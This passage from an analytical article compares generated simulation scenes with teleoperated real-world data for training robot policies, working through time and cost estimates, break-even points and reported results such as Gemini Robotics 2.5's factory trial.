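Building the scene takes two thirds of the original three-week project and becomes 20 times faster, which would make the whole project 2.7 times faster if nothing else changed. Checking and correction add eight hours, which reduces the speedup to 2.3 times, so the project takes six and a half working days.

Getting from days to hours requires the model to take over the other stages too. It largely did so in the cornhole demonstration, but that task needed no long training, a miss did no damage, and nobody required a failure rate below 1%. A few hours is believable for such a task, though 何's report is the only evidence for the figure. For a task with a stiff pedal, a soft object or a customer who requires a low failure rate, a twofold or threefold saving seems a safer guess than a twentyfold one.

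### Real-world data at scale

Google is also pursuing the main alternative, which is to collect large amounts of data from real robots. In July 2026, Apptronik, the maker of Apollo 2, opened a 90,000-square-foot (8,400-square-metre) "Robot Park" in Austin, Texas, to collect real-world training data with Google DeepMind, according to *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (Abdullahi, 2026).

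Training on real data doesn't require estimating friction, and a recording of a robot folding a towel can help train many later policies. But teleoperation occupies both a person and a robot for the whole recording. Yu and colleagues measured how long it takes to produce demonstrations, not how much it costs. Their Real2Render2Real system starts from a phone scan of the objects and a single video of a person doing the task. After ten minutes of human work, one consumer graphics chip produces demonstrations 27 times as fast as one teleoperator.

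The system tracks how the object moves in the video, adapts that path to new starting positions, and calculates the joint angles that would keep the robot's hand on the object. It then draws the scene from slightly different camera positions and in different lighting. It doesn't simulate forces, so the software places the object at the hand in every frame.

Yu and colleagues ran 1,050 tests on a real robot and found that policies trained this way could match policies trained on 150 teleoperated demonstrations. A team training a robot to move a mug onto a coffee maker may therefore not need calibrated friction or even a physics engine. Skipping these wouldn't work for cornhole, because the bag flies and slides after it leaves the hand.

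The speed advantage is less than 27-fold if a robot learns less from a generated demonstration than from a real one. At a minute each, 150 real demonstrations take two and a half hours. If it takes 1,000 generated demonstrations to match them, the chip needs 37 minutes to produce them. Adding the ten minutes of preparation brings the total to 47 minutes, which is about three times as fast. The human work still falls from 150 minutes to ten.

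These times also make teleoperation look fairly cheap for a single simple task. If an operator and a robot together cost $100 an hour (also an assumed figure), 150 demonstrations cost $250, not counting breaks and resets. That is more than the $57 for one generated scene but less than the $640 for four uncached attempts. An engineer still has to check the scene in either case. Simulation has a clearer advantage when the policy needs thousands of examples with different objects, because every additional example adds to the cost of teleoperation.

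On November 10, Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, one of Google's dedicated robot models. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids with a pipette, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The gains in success are presumably relative, so a 100% increase could mean a rise from 45% to 90% or from 10% to 20%.

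In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands, while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网 notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. If the figure counts single brackets and the robot sorts two a minute, it would get about five wrong every hour.

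Adapting the model to this job also took time. 宋子乔 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reports that Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, credited a few weeks of further training with a marked improvement and said that performance fell only slightly on the real production line. Cardenas has an interest in the result, but a few weeks is a useful baseline. A scene that took hours to generate would be a faster alternative only if it led to a similar success rate.

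Training on real data is getting faster too. In July, Google DeepMind said its smaller model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. In some cases, generated scenes therefore compete with hours of real data as well as with weeks of manual modelling.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The SimFoundry and tabletop results suggest that, for now, generated simulation will supplement real data. Even Vedder, who is confident about training in simulation, expects large-scale imitation to come first.

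Real demonstrations and generated simulations should work well together because reinforcement learning needs some attempts to succeed before it can make success more likely. An untrained policy that gets a cup into a bin once in 10,000 simulated attempts gets almost no guidance from the score. If training on real demonstrations first raises its success rate to one in five, the same 10,000 attempts include 2,000 successes. Demonstrations from places like Robot Park could therefore make each generated scene more useful.

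Simulation can replace some of the real data for a particular task. A team that would have recorded 500 demonstrations might record 50 and generate the rest. It might record none if the objects are rigid and the task is short, as the successes with pots and dishes suggest. But 50 demonstrations are enough only if the robot already has general skills, and so far those have come mostly from data recorded on real robots.

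A better test than Google's would give two teams the same robot, starting policy and budget. One team would spend the budget on generated scenes and the other on teleoperation, and both would try to reach a 95% success rate on a dozen unfamiliar tasks. Comparing the money and hours each team spent per task, including failures, would show where one kind of data stops being a good substitute for the other.

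### Who gains most

Antipov expects automated scene building to help most where conditions keep changing, such as in warehouses, on production lines and with service robots. The arithmetic mostly supports this, because the saving per repetition is larger when a task is repeated fewer times. In the invented budget, a generated scene saves 68 working hours, or about $6,700 after paying for tokens. That is $6.70 per repetition for a task repeated 1,000 times, and less than a cent for one repeated a million times.

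A factory that repeats one task a million times has more to gain from reliability than from cheaper scenes. Cutting its failure rate from 4% to 1% would prevent 30,000 failures and, at 50 cents each, save $15,000, more than twice the saving on the scene. Such a factory can afford to have engineers measure every part and might use generated scenes mainly to test rare problems, such as a bracket that arrives upside down.

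Users with small, changing tasks save more on each repetition, but many of them would still find the set-up too expensive. Suppose a workshop pays someone $1,200 a week to do a job that a robot could take over completely. At $100 an hour, the 120-hour set-up costs $12,000, so the job has to last ten weeks for the savings in wages to cover it, leaving aside the price of the robot. With a generated scene, the 52-hour set-up costs about $5,300 and the job has to last a little over four weeks. Workshops whose jobs last roughly four to ten weeks therefore gain the most at this stage. A workshop that changes jobs every week would break even only if the whole set-up, including the checks and the real tests, took no more than 12 hours.
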